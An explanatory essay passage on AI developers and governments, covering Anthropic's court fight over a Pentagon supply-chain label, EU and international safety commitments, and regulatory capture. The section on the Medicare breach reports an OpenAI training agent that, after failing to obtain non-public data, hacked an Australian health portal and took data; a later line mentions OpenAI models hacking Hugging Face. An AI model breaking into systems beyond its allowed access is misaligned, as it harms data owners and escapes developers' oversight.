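In the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that this counts as manipulation even if the company means well. The legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," he wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use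 of Claude. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless because Anthropic had later made its case to the Pentagon and lost.

Henderson thought that "manipulate," which appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage," meant something deceptive and subversive, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the Secretary and being labeled a security threat.

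Her reading is more convincing. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading a Secretary could probably exclude any of them. The majority might answer that he must still find a real risk to national security, but it gave him wide discretion over what counts as one.

The two courts' rulings on the statutes can both be right, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Their free speech rulings are harder to reconcile. The majority asked whether officials had excluded Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, and found that they had not. Lin asked whether officials had punished it for airing the contract dispute in public, and the memo's complaints about the press are good evidence for her view that they had.

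On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive. After Lin's ruling, Axios expected the government to appeal that one as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

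For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including products that contractors supply. Lin's ruling barred the administration from enforcing the wider federal cut-off, CBS News reported.

### What the rival developers agreed to

The Pentagon had also awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Google and xAI, now SpaceXAI, in July. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when the platform opened that December. After Hegseth's January order, any company that wanted a new AI contract had to accept "any lawful use." xAI accepted that standard for classified work in February. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised the concerns it was raising.

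OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, with its own safety systems around them. Critics found the timing and the wording suspicious. Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and OpenAI added more explicit language on surveilling Americans.

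In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and some of its public statements lies. He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the customer, so his judgment deserves some caution. OpenAI also got written limits on the same two subjects. The main difference is that much of its contract relied on existing law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed more. If Congress or the Pentagon loosened its rules on autonomous weapons, OpenAI's limit could loosen too.

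Some employees of the companies that gained from Anthropic's exclusion objected to it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, OpenAI and Google staff acting in their personal capacities filed a brief supporting Anthropic within days of its lawsuit. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers. They had professional reasons to worry, since the government could also punish their own employers for such talk.

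Many in the public also took Anthropic's side. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, though people also download apps out of curiosity about a company in the news, so the ranking is weak evidence of lasting support.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The dispute immediately hurt Anthropic's business. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and other agencies had stopped using Claude or begun to. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

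Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of restrictions could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients. It estimated its total loss for 2026 at several billion dollars. Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high because it was seeking an injunction. The court granted the injunction in March, so nobody found out whether the estimate was right. After that ruling, the administration removed its labels and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

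In April the D.C. Circuit gave the figures less weight, setting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of a military at war. Anthropic's record stock market debut in November, less than two months after it lost in Washington, suggests the judges were right to think the company would survive. But investors were buying a fast-growing business with very capable models, and might have paid more if the Pentagon hadn't blacklisted it.

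The NSA and NASA began using Mythos in April, the month after the designation, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government might argue that a tool for finding software flaws is less risky than a model inside a weapons system. Even so, officials evidently trusted the company enough to use its best model to examine important software.

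Anthropic also gained some unexpected allies. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs in its support. So did TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, and the Information Technology Industry Council, which Anthropic later quit over a disagreement about chips. AFPI said it had filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals case.

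The groups that backed Anthropic in the dispute were partly defending their own members. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the precedent troubling and warned of more uncertainty for contractors. Backing Anthropic did not mean that these groups supported its policies. It's also hard to find a law that passed or failed because of the dispute.

### What other companies can learn from it

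Whether a company can safely refuse the government in private depends on which court is right. If officials punished Anthropic mainly for its publicity, as Lin found, a rival might refuse a contract on principle and avoid punishment by saying nothing. If the refusal itself was enough, as the D.C. Circuit held, silence would not have helped. Anthropic warns in its petition that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

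Companies can reduce the risk by settling their limits before the military depends on their products. Lawfare thought Hegseth's actions had serious legal problems, but it acknowledged early on that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues." A customer understandably worries about a supplier whose terms might interfere with an operation. Anthropic had disclosed its two limits from the start, but neither side seems to have worked out what would happen in an emergency.

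Anthropic also had the means to fight. It had lawyers for two federal cases, many customers outside government, and a model that agencies wanted enough to find ways around the dispute. A start-up that sold mainly to the Pentagon could have gone bankrupt before March 26. Anthropic's case is therefore better evidence of what a leading developer can survive than of what most contractors can.

### Should the same government be able to block models?

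In March 2026, Anthropic sued the administration, accusing it of abusing one of its powers. Three months later, it asked Congress to give the government an additional power, with rules attached. However, the Pentagon case shows how officials and judges may treat such rules.

Congress wrote both supply-chain laws to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive systems. The D.C. Circuit read one of them to cover an American company that had openly stated its terms. A law that let officials block any model posing an "unacceptable" risk could be read just as broadly, so lawmakers would need to define the risk precisely and require published evidence of it.

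Judicial review after the fact may not protect a company much. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon in wartime and excused the lack of advance notice. More than eight months after it sued, Anthropic was still waiting for relief in that court. This makes it easier to see why the October draft bill requires officials to go to a judge first, but it doesn't justify the very high standard the draft sets for them to act.

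Amodei's November 30 outline omits that requirement, even though he had lost to the Pentagon in court two months earlier. The omission is some evidence that he means what he says about the danger, since his own company would be among the first that a hostile agency could block.

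## How have developers dealt with governments outside the United States?

The European Union has binding rules for frontier models, and most of the large American developers have signed the code of practice that explains how to follow them. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only one of its three chapters. Elsewhere, developers have mostly made voluntary promises, first in Seoul in 2024 and then in Paris in November 2026. Australia is planning its own law after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal and the company took about a month to report it.

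### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. Models above the 10^25 threshold, including open ones, carry the extra duties on testing, incidents and security.

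The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must convince the AI Office in some other way.

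Under the safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework, as it must in California, but it gives the full document to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where necessary. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. CSIS notes that the Act doesn't require third-party evaluations. The Code generally does for the most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

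### What the companies asked for

In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a white paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not be treated as "high-risk" by default. That label brings strict requirements for human oversight and record-keeping. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems that generate text or images people might mistake for human work. Time magazine obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and published its contents in June 2023.

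OpenAI got both requests, since the final Act does neither thing. Google and Microsoft had argued that the burden should fall on companies that use a model for a risky purpose. They were only partly successful, because the Act also gives the model's developer duties.

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license AI. Eight days later, he said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat two days later. The US agency he proposed would have given regulators more power over OpenAI than anything in the EU draft.

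In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for models with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral had also lobbied for lighter rules. The final deal kept the binding rules, with the partial exemption for open models. It's hard to say how much any company influenced this, because several governments wanted to protect their own AI industries anyway.

### Who signed the Code

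OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. Google signed but complained that the code and the EU's AI Act could slow Europe's AI development. Its concerns included copyright and the exposure of trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. At the time, Meta still released its main models openly, which makes them harder to monitor after release because other people run their own copies. The Act still applied to Meta even though it hadn't signed the Code.

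xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright chapter an overreach and said that other parts of the rules would harm innovation. This is an odd result for a company with a notably thin safety framework, though the copyright chapter probably threatened its access to training data more than the safety chapter threatened its products.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave them part of what they wanted by postponing the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on the Chinese business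 news site Yicai. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule.

The European Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict access to the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

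The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face weeks earlier, and Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. 高 reports that the Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from companies that build on the models.

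The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups were urging European leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Requesting information is the mildest of the Commission's powers, but developers have to answer, whereas an American agency testing models under a voluntary agreement depends on the company's willingness to cooperate.

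### What the companies promised in Seoul

Twenty companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Britain and South Korea arranged for the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable in a safety framework, published by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

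In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the independent evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025. All six developers named above were among them, but xAI had only a draft at the deadline and did not finish its policy until August.

It is harder to tell whether developers have kept their other promises. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its transparency commitments because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March but published detailed safety information only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its promises. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing such information, so both sides could claim to be right.

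CSIS rates the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal as the two lightest of the nine frameworks it compared. Companies may prefer to choose their own safety methods, and CSIS doesn't conclude that they want little safety. The Seoul commitments still gave legislators a model, since publishing a safety framework became the central duty in SB 53 a year later.

### The Paris Call

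President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on November 9, 2026, most of them by video. The declaration they produced has three parts, set out in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026):

1. Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and set up a public repository.
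2. Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," and make sure they can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
3. Everyone will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers a confidential channel.

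The signers also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, but many of those standards don't exist yet, and the declaration sets no deadline for writing them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth, and also notes that the Call sets no shared limits on risk.

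On November 9, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies as signers and said the statement was still open to others. By the next day, the Dutch government's list had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitted Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face are on both lists.

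Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are on neither list. The United States and China didn't sign either, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. All three companies had signed President Trump's accord six weeks earlier, so they evidently don't object to voluntary safety promises as such. The Paris text involves more public disclosure and gives foreign governments a role, and either may have put them off. Microsoft signed the Paris text but not Trump's accord.

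The promise about shutting down models closely resembles a duty in SB 1047. Both covered only models under the developer's control, but California's attorney general could have enforced the duty in the bill. CSIS calls this "kill switch" one of the bill's most controversial provisions and found it in none of the newer bills it studied from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 outright but accepted a very similar commitment in Paris.

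### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training an internal agent that lacked the safeguards of its public models. While working on a task about medical spending, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

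Emails and text messages released by the Australian government show how slowly the news traveled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing past training and test runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for tips from the public |
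| September 11 | Services Australia's staff notice the email, about 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of it |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and at least another four to report it. The government then took nine days to tell its leaders. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the time between OpenAI noticing the breach and reporting it. To catch the breach sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better while they were running.

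Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident at the United Nations later that month and criticized the delay. After OpenAI apologized, he called the company "very constructive and open," according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 and instead sent Jason Kwon, who had written OpenAI's letter against SB 1047. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now knew it should report a breach early, even before it had all the facts.

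He also said the company would support mandatory breach reporting in Australia and elsewhere (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner." Anthropic had found no breaches of Australian government sites, so nobody could test that claim.

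On November 10 the Australian government announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. The companies would have to publish safety frameworks, secure their models, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. One is to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its own model (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Such a crime would go much further than any of the US state laws, which punish companies mainly for breaking their reporting duties or their own frameworks.

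Australia was already moving toward regulation before its government knew about the breach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes an office established on July 15 to write mandatory standards, and the law firm White & Case, in its *Australian AI Update*, already expected legislation early in 2027. But in July the government stressed its commitments on copyright and data centers, including their energy and water use, and by November it was promising detailed safety rules for frontier models. OpenAI also lost much of its standing to argue against those rules.

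### Do companies take the same position abroad as at home?

| Company | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 | US state rules on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Endorsed SB 53 and stricter laws since |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Resisted new rules in California, then backed similar laws elsewhere |
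| Google | Signed | Signed, with complaints | Signed | Did not sign | Opposed SB 1047 and the Massachusetts text |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Lobbied for a moratorium on state AI laws |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed | Did not sign | Opposed SB 1047; lobbied for a moratorium |
| SpaceXAI | Signed as xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed | Did not sign | Musk said California should probably pass SB 1047 |

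Anthropic has most consistently supported legal requirements for safety frameworks, backing them in Europe and in every US state that has passed them. Meta has consistently resisted binding rules, though it published the framework it promised in Seoul.

OpenAI's position varied more from one government to another. In its August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared companies some duplicate work, but Californians would have learned less, because the Code lets a company keep most of its framework confidential, while SB 53 requires the company to publish one. OpenAI has since endorsed the publication requirement in Illinois.

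OpenAI's record on incident reports is less flattering. In May 2026 it endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but that summer it waited about four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The Illinois deadline was not yet in force and might not have covered an incident that did so little damage, but OpenAI could still have chosen to tell Australia within 72 hours.

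Google and Microsoft can reasonably say that one law for the whole European market is easier to follow than fifty state laws. But the European rules also weaken the companies' complaint that a state requirement to have a framework would cost too much, because a developer that has already written one for the EU can reuse most of it in California.

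## Does developers' support for regulation serve the public or themselves?

Support for regulation can serve both, because a rule that protects the public may also protect the company that asked for it. Some critics accuse frontier developers of wanting strict rules that shut out start-ups. Others accuse them of backing weak rules to keep strict ones away, and there is more evidence for this second charge. The audits and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now support would do little to limit competition, because they would cost a large company very little and wouldn't apply to most start-ups.

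### Where the idea of capture comes from

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the term. Stigler thought of regulation as a product that companies want because it can, among other things, keep out new competitors, and that politicians supply in return for support.

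Stigler took his explanation of why companies usually win from another economist, Mancur Olson. A few producers with a lot at stake will organize, lobby and pay for campaigns, while millions of consumers who each lose a little will not (ProMarket, 2021). Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit.

Another ProMarket essay on the article points out that this claims too much. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version, in which a rule can do real good and still hurt competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. American drug companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank law of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its paperwork led many smaller banks to leave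 the business.

Economists call a related strategy raising rivals' costs. A company may support a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, because they then have to raise prices, spend less on their products or leave the market. A rule can have this effect even if it applies equally to every company. A large company can spread a fixed cost over more sales than a small one, and a company that already meets a requirement voluntarily pays little extra when it becomes mandatory.

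Capture theorists also talk about "Bootleggers and Baptists." In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the bans because they profited from selling liquor illegally. The R Street Institute applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison helps explain how a law might attract enough support to pass, but it doesn't show that the moral argument for the law is wrong. It also fits the history of AI regulation rather badly, because most of the companies cast as bootleggers fought SB 1047. Anthropic is hard to place in the comparison because it both makes the safety argument and sells AI models.

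### What would prove capture?

Suppose a developer asks for an audit law and the legislature passes one. The developer may have persuaded the legislators, the legislators may have wanted the law anyway, or both may have responded to the same alarming test results. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard addresses this problem in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014). Researchers have long found correlations between what an industry wants and what officials do, but a correlation doesn't show that the industry caused the decision or that the public was harmed by it. Researchers also have no agreed index of capture, according to another ProMarket essay.

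*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for regulatory capture. The policy must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have produced it through some identifiable mechanism. By this definition, it isn't capture when a company persuades a legislature to pass a good law, or when a legislature writes a bad law by itself.

New York's RAISE Act comes closer to meeting both conditions for capture than most AI laws. OpenAI urged the governor to use California's weaker terms, and she proposed nearly the same text. But technology lobbyists and investors were also pressing her, and she may have thought that matching California's law was better policy. Proving capture would require showing that OpenAI's request changed her decision and that the original bill would have been better for New Yorkers.

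California's SB 53 is a weaker example. Legislators removed the independent audits before Anthropic endorsed the bill, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic asked them to.

### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They describe the study as interviews with 17 experts, but one interview was with a group, so they spoke to more than 17 people. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and foundations. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

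| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuading officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research or supplying its computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing favorable facts about a model and withholding others |
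| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping the press coverage that officials read |

These figures count how often experts mentioned a channel and don't measure how well it worked. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to name what is on it. Still, the top result fits later events well. Several interviewees worried that companies set the agenda by publishing their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A year and a half later, SB 53 made such documents compulsory and let each company choose its own standards. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

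Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, rather than to strict rules that protect the leading companies. Most also didn't think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Only three interviewees discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said that AI developers had yet to commercialize their products successfully, so they had no market position to protect. That was fair in early 2024 but is now badly out of date. The other said barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs." This reason has held up better, because a company that can pay for such a run can also pay for an audit.

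A former congressional staffer gave the best explanation of how a safety law could still help a large company. The company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it needn't spend more but its competitors must catch up. This fits Anthropic's position on safety frameworks and outside reviews rather well, but it would also fit a company that adopted good practices first and then sincerely wanted others to follow.

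*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used far more data to test one possible channel of influence, written comments to federal agencies. Scholars of "information capture" worry that companies can gain control by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else can match.

The researchers found 40 requests for comment on AI, from ten agencies, that had led to some government response. They started with 13,698 comments and removed short ones and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against 101 documents that people had marked by hand.

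Businesses submitted 709 of the comments and cited sources less often than any other kind of organization. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Trade associations cited law more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies speak from experience and leave the legal case to their associations.

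Commenters often cited their own work, but 38 organizations from industry, universities and civil society made 55 percent of these self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of those citations were to papers that hadn't yet been peer-reviewed.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give industry little control of information. That is probably right about citations, but counting citations misses the information that developers control most. Officials may learn more from a comment that reports a company's own test results, as Anthropic's did in 2025, than from a long bibliography, even if the comment cites almost nothing. The business category also includes every kind of company that commented, so its averages are weak evidence about six frontier developers.

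The study didn't measure whether any comment changed a rule, but Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's work on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies also have better channels than public comments, including private briefings, lobbying and testimony.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety techniques to influence regulation. It borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's study of how file-sharing programs dealt with copyright. A company can use technology to avoid a law, as when it trains on synthetic data and argues that privacy rules don't apply, or to change what law gets written.

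Their best example of the latter is the testing of dangerous capabilities. Developers present these tests as rigorous enough to support their voluntary commitments, under which they strengthen safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. But they tell legislators that the science of testing is too young for binding rules. OpenAI called the science "nascent" in 2023. Anthropic wrote during the SB 1047 debate that the immaturity of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." If lawmakers accept both claims, the companies will keep regulating themselves while lawmakers wait for the science to improve.

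Both claims can be true, since a test may be good enough to prompt caution inside a company but too crude to decide a lawsuit. Yew and Judge don't say that safety techniques fail to protect anyone, or that companies always have a hidden motive. Their argument explains Anthropic's later behavior less well. In 2026 the company argued that the evidence was now good enough for compulsory outside evaluation, when a company that only wanted delay could have kept saying that the science was at an early stage.

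The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and counts 249 cases of them in 100 news articles from 2023 to 2025 about the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. This is a useful catalog of tactics, but journalists write about lobbying when it looks suspicious, and a news report of a tactic doesn't prove that the policy changed.

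*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites Metcalf (2025), who gives reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI particularly. The technology changes fast, the companies know much more about it than their regulators do, and there are few companies. By Olson's reasoning, a handful of large companies should find it easy to organize. In practice, though, the frontier developers have often lobbied against one another, which gives officials several competing accounts of what a rule would do.

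### An example with numbers

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers whose models pass a compute threshold and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Suppose three companies all pass the compute threshold, and a yearly audit costs each covered company $5 million. All the figures in this table are invented.

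| | Start-up | Mid-sized laboratory | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $20 million | $400 million | $50 billion |
| AI research spending | $100 million | $1.2 billion | $20 billion |
| Does the rule cover it? | No | Yes, because of its spending | Yes, on both tests |
| Audit cost as a share of revenue | None (25% if covered) | 1.25% | 0.01% |
| Audit cost as a share of research spending | None (5% if covered) | 0.42% | 0.025% |

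If the rule had no thresholds, the audit would cost the start-up a quarter of its revenue and the giant a ten-thousandth. That would be a serious barrier to entry, which is what people usually have in mind when they warn of capture.

The thresholds remove most of the problem. The start-up pays nothing, so the rule slightly favors it over both larger companies. Suppose its revenue triples every year, to $60 million, $180 million and then $540 million. It comes under the rule in the third year, when the audit costs 0.9 percent of its revenue. A $5 million audit costs any company that qualifies through revenue at most 1 percent of that revenue, and any company that qualifies through spending at most half a percent of its research budget.

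The mid-sized laboratory has more reason to complain, because it pays 125 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. The spending test covers the kind of well-funded challenger that an established company might want to slow down. But this challenger can also train a model as dangerous as the giant's, so a company that cared only about safety would want the test to cover it too.

The giant might not gain enough from the rule to justify lobbying for it, and a company looking for a barrier to competition could surely find a better one. Suppose the audit costs the mid-sized laboratory $20 million in lost sales, half of those sales go to the giant, and the giant keeps 60 cents of each dollar as profit. The giant gains $6 million and pays $5 million for its own audit, leaving it $1 million ahead. Anthropic spent more than three times that on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

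Other rules could provide it:

- **A much higher fixed cost.** If compliance cost $100 million, the mid-sized laboratory would lose 25 percent of its revenue and the giant 0.2 percent.
- **Delay.** If a review held up a model that the mid-sized laboratory expected to bring in half its revenue, each month would cost it about $17 million, more than three times the audit fee. The giant could live on its older products.
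- **Vague duties.** Large companies can pay lawyers to work out what an unclear rule requires. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* makes this complaint about proposed European rules on sensitive data, under which small firms would struggle to document what counts as an "appropriate" safeguard.
- **A license that officials can withhold.** A slow or friendly agency could keep newcomers waiting for years. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for licensing fits Stigler's theory better than anything the company has asked for since, though it would have applied only above a certain scale.

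Thresholds also go out of date. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed limit based on a model's characteristics will cover more companies as the technology advances, including small ones that can't easily comply. He would rather regulate firms than models. Revenue and spending tests partly do this, although legislators would still need to update the dollar amounts.

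Protecting small companies from regulation reduces safety. Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn’t* notes that limits based on the cost of developing a model can miss cheaper models that are just as capable. Anthropic's thresholds would miss a dangerous model from the start-up in the table. Legislators could cover that model by basing the rules on capabilities instead, but the start-up would then have to pay for the tests. A rule can hardly spare every small company and catch every dangerous model, so any threshold lawmakers choose will be open to criticism.

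### The critics' case and the companies' case

Dickinson argues against new AI laws on free-market grounds. He expects large technology companies to help write any AI-specific rules, which will then protect them from competitors. He also thinks legislators know too little about how the technology will develop to write good rules. He would rely mostly on general laws about fraud, contracts and injury, which apply to everyone and can be adapted gradually by courts.

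Relying on general liability law would leave less for companies to capture. But lawsuits come after the injury, and the AI laws at issue concern catastrophes that kill dozens of people or more. Courts can't deal with these by adapting gradually, because they must not happen even once. General liability law is also biased towards large companies, because they can afford better lawyers.

Critics on the other side think the companies want too little regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how companies signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute and welcomed a system that relied on their expertise. Much of the industry then fought SB 1047, which would have imposed fairly narrow duties. On this view, companies support weak laws to avoid stronger ones. Several developers also want a federal law that would override state laws, which fits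 this view.

It fits Anthropic less well, because the company supports the Massachusetts text and wants states to keep going further. But these critics could fairly point to its October draft bill, which would have overridden many state laws.

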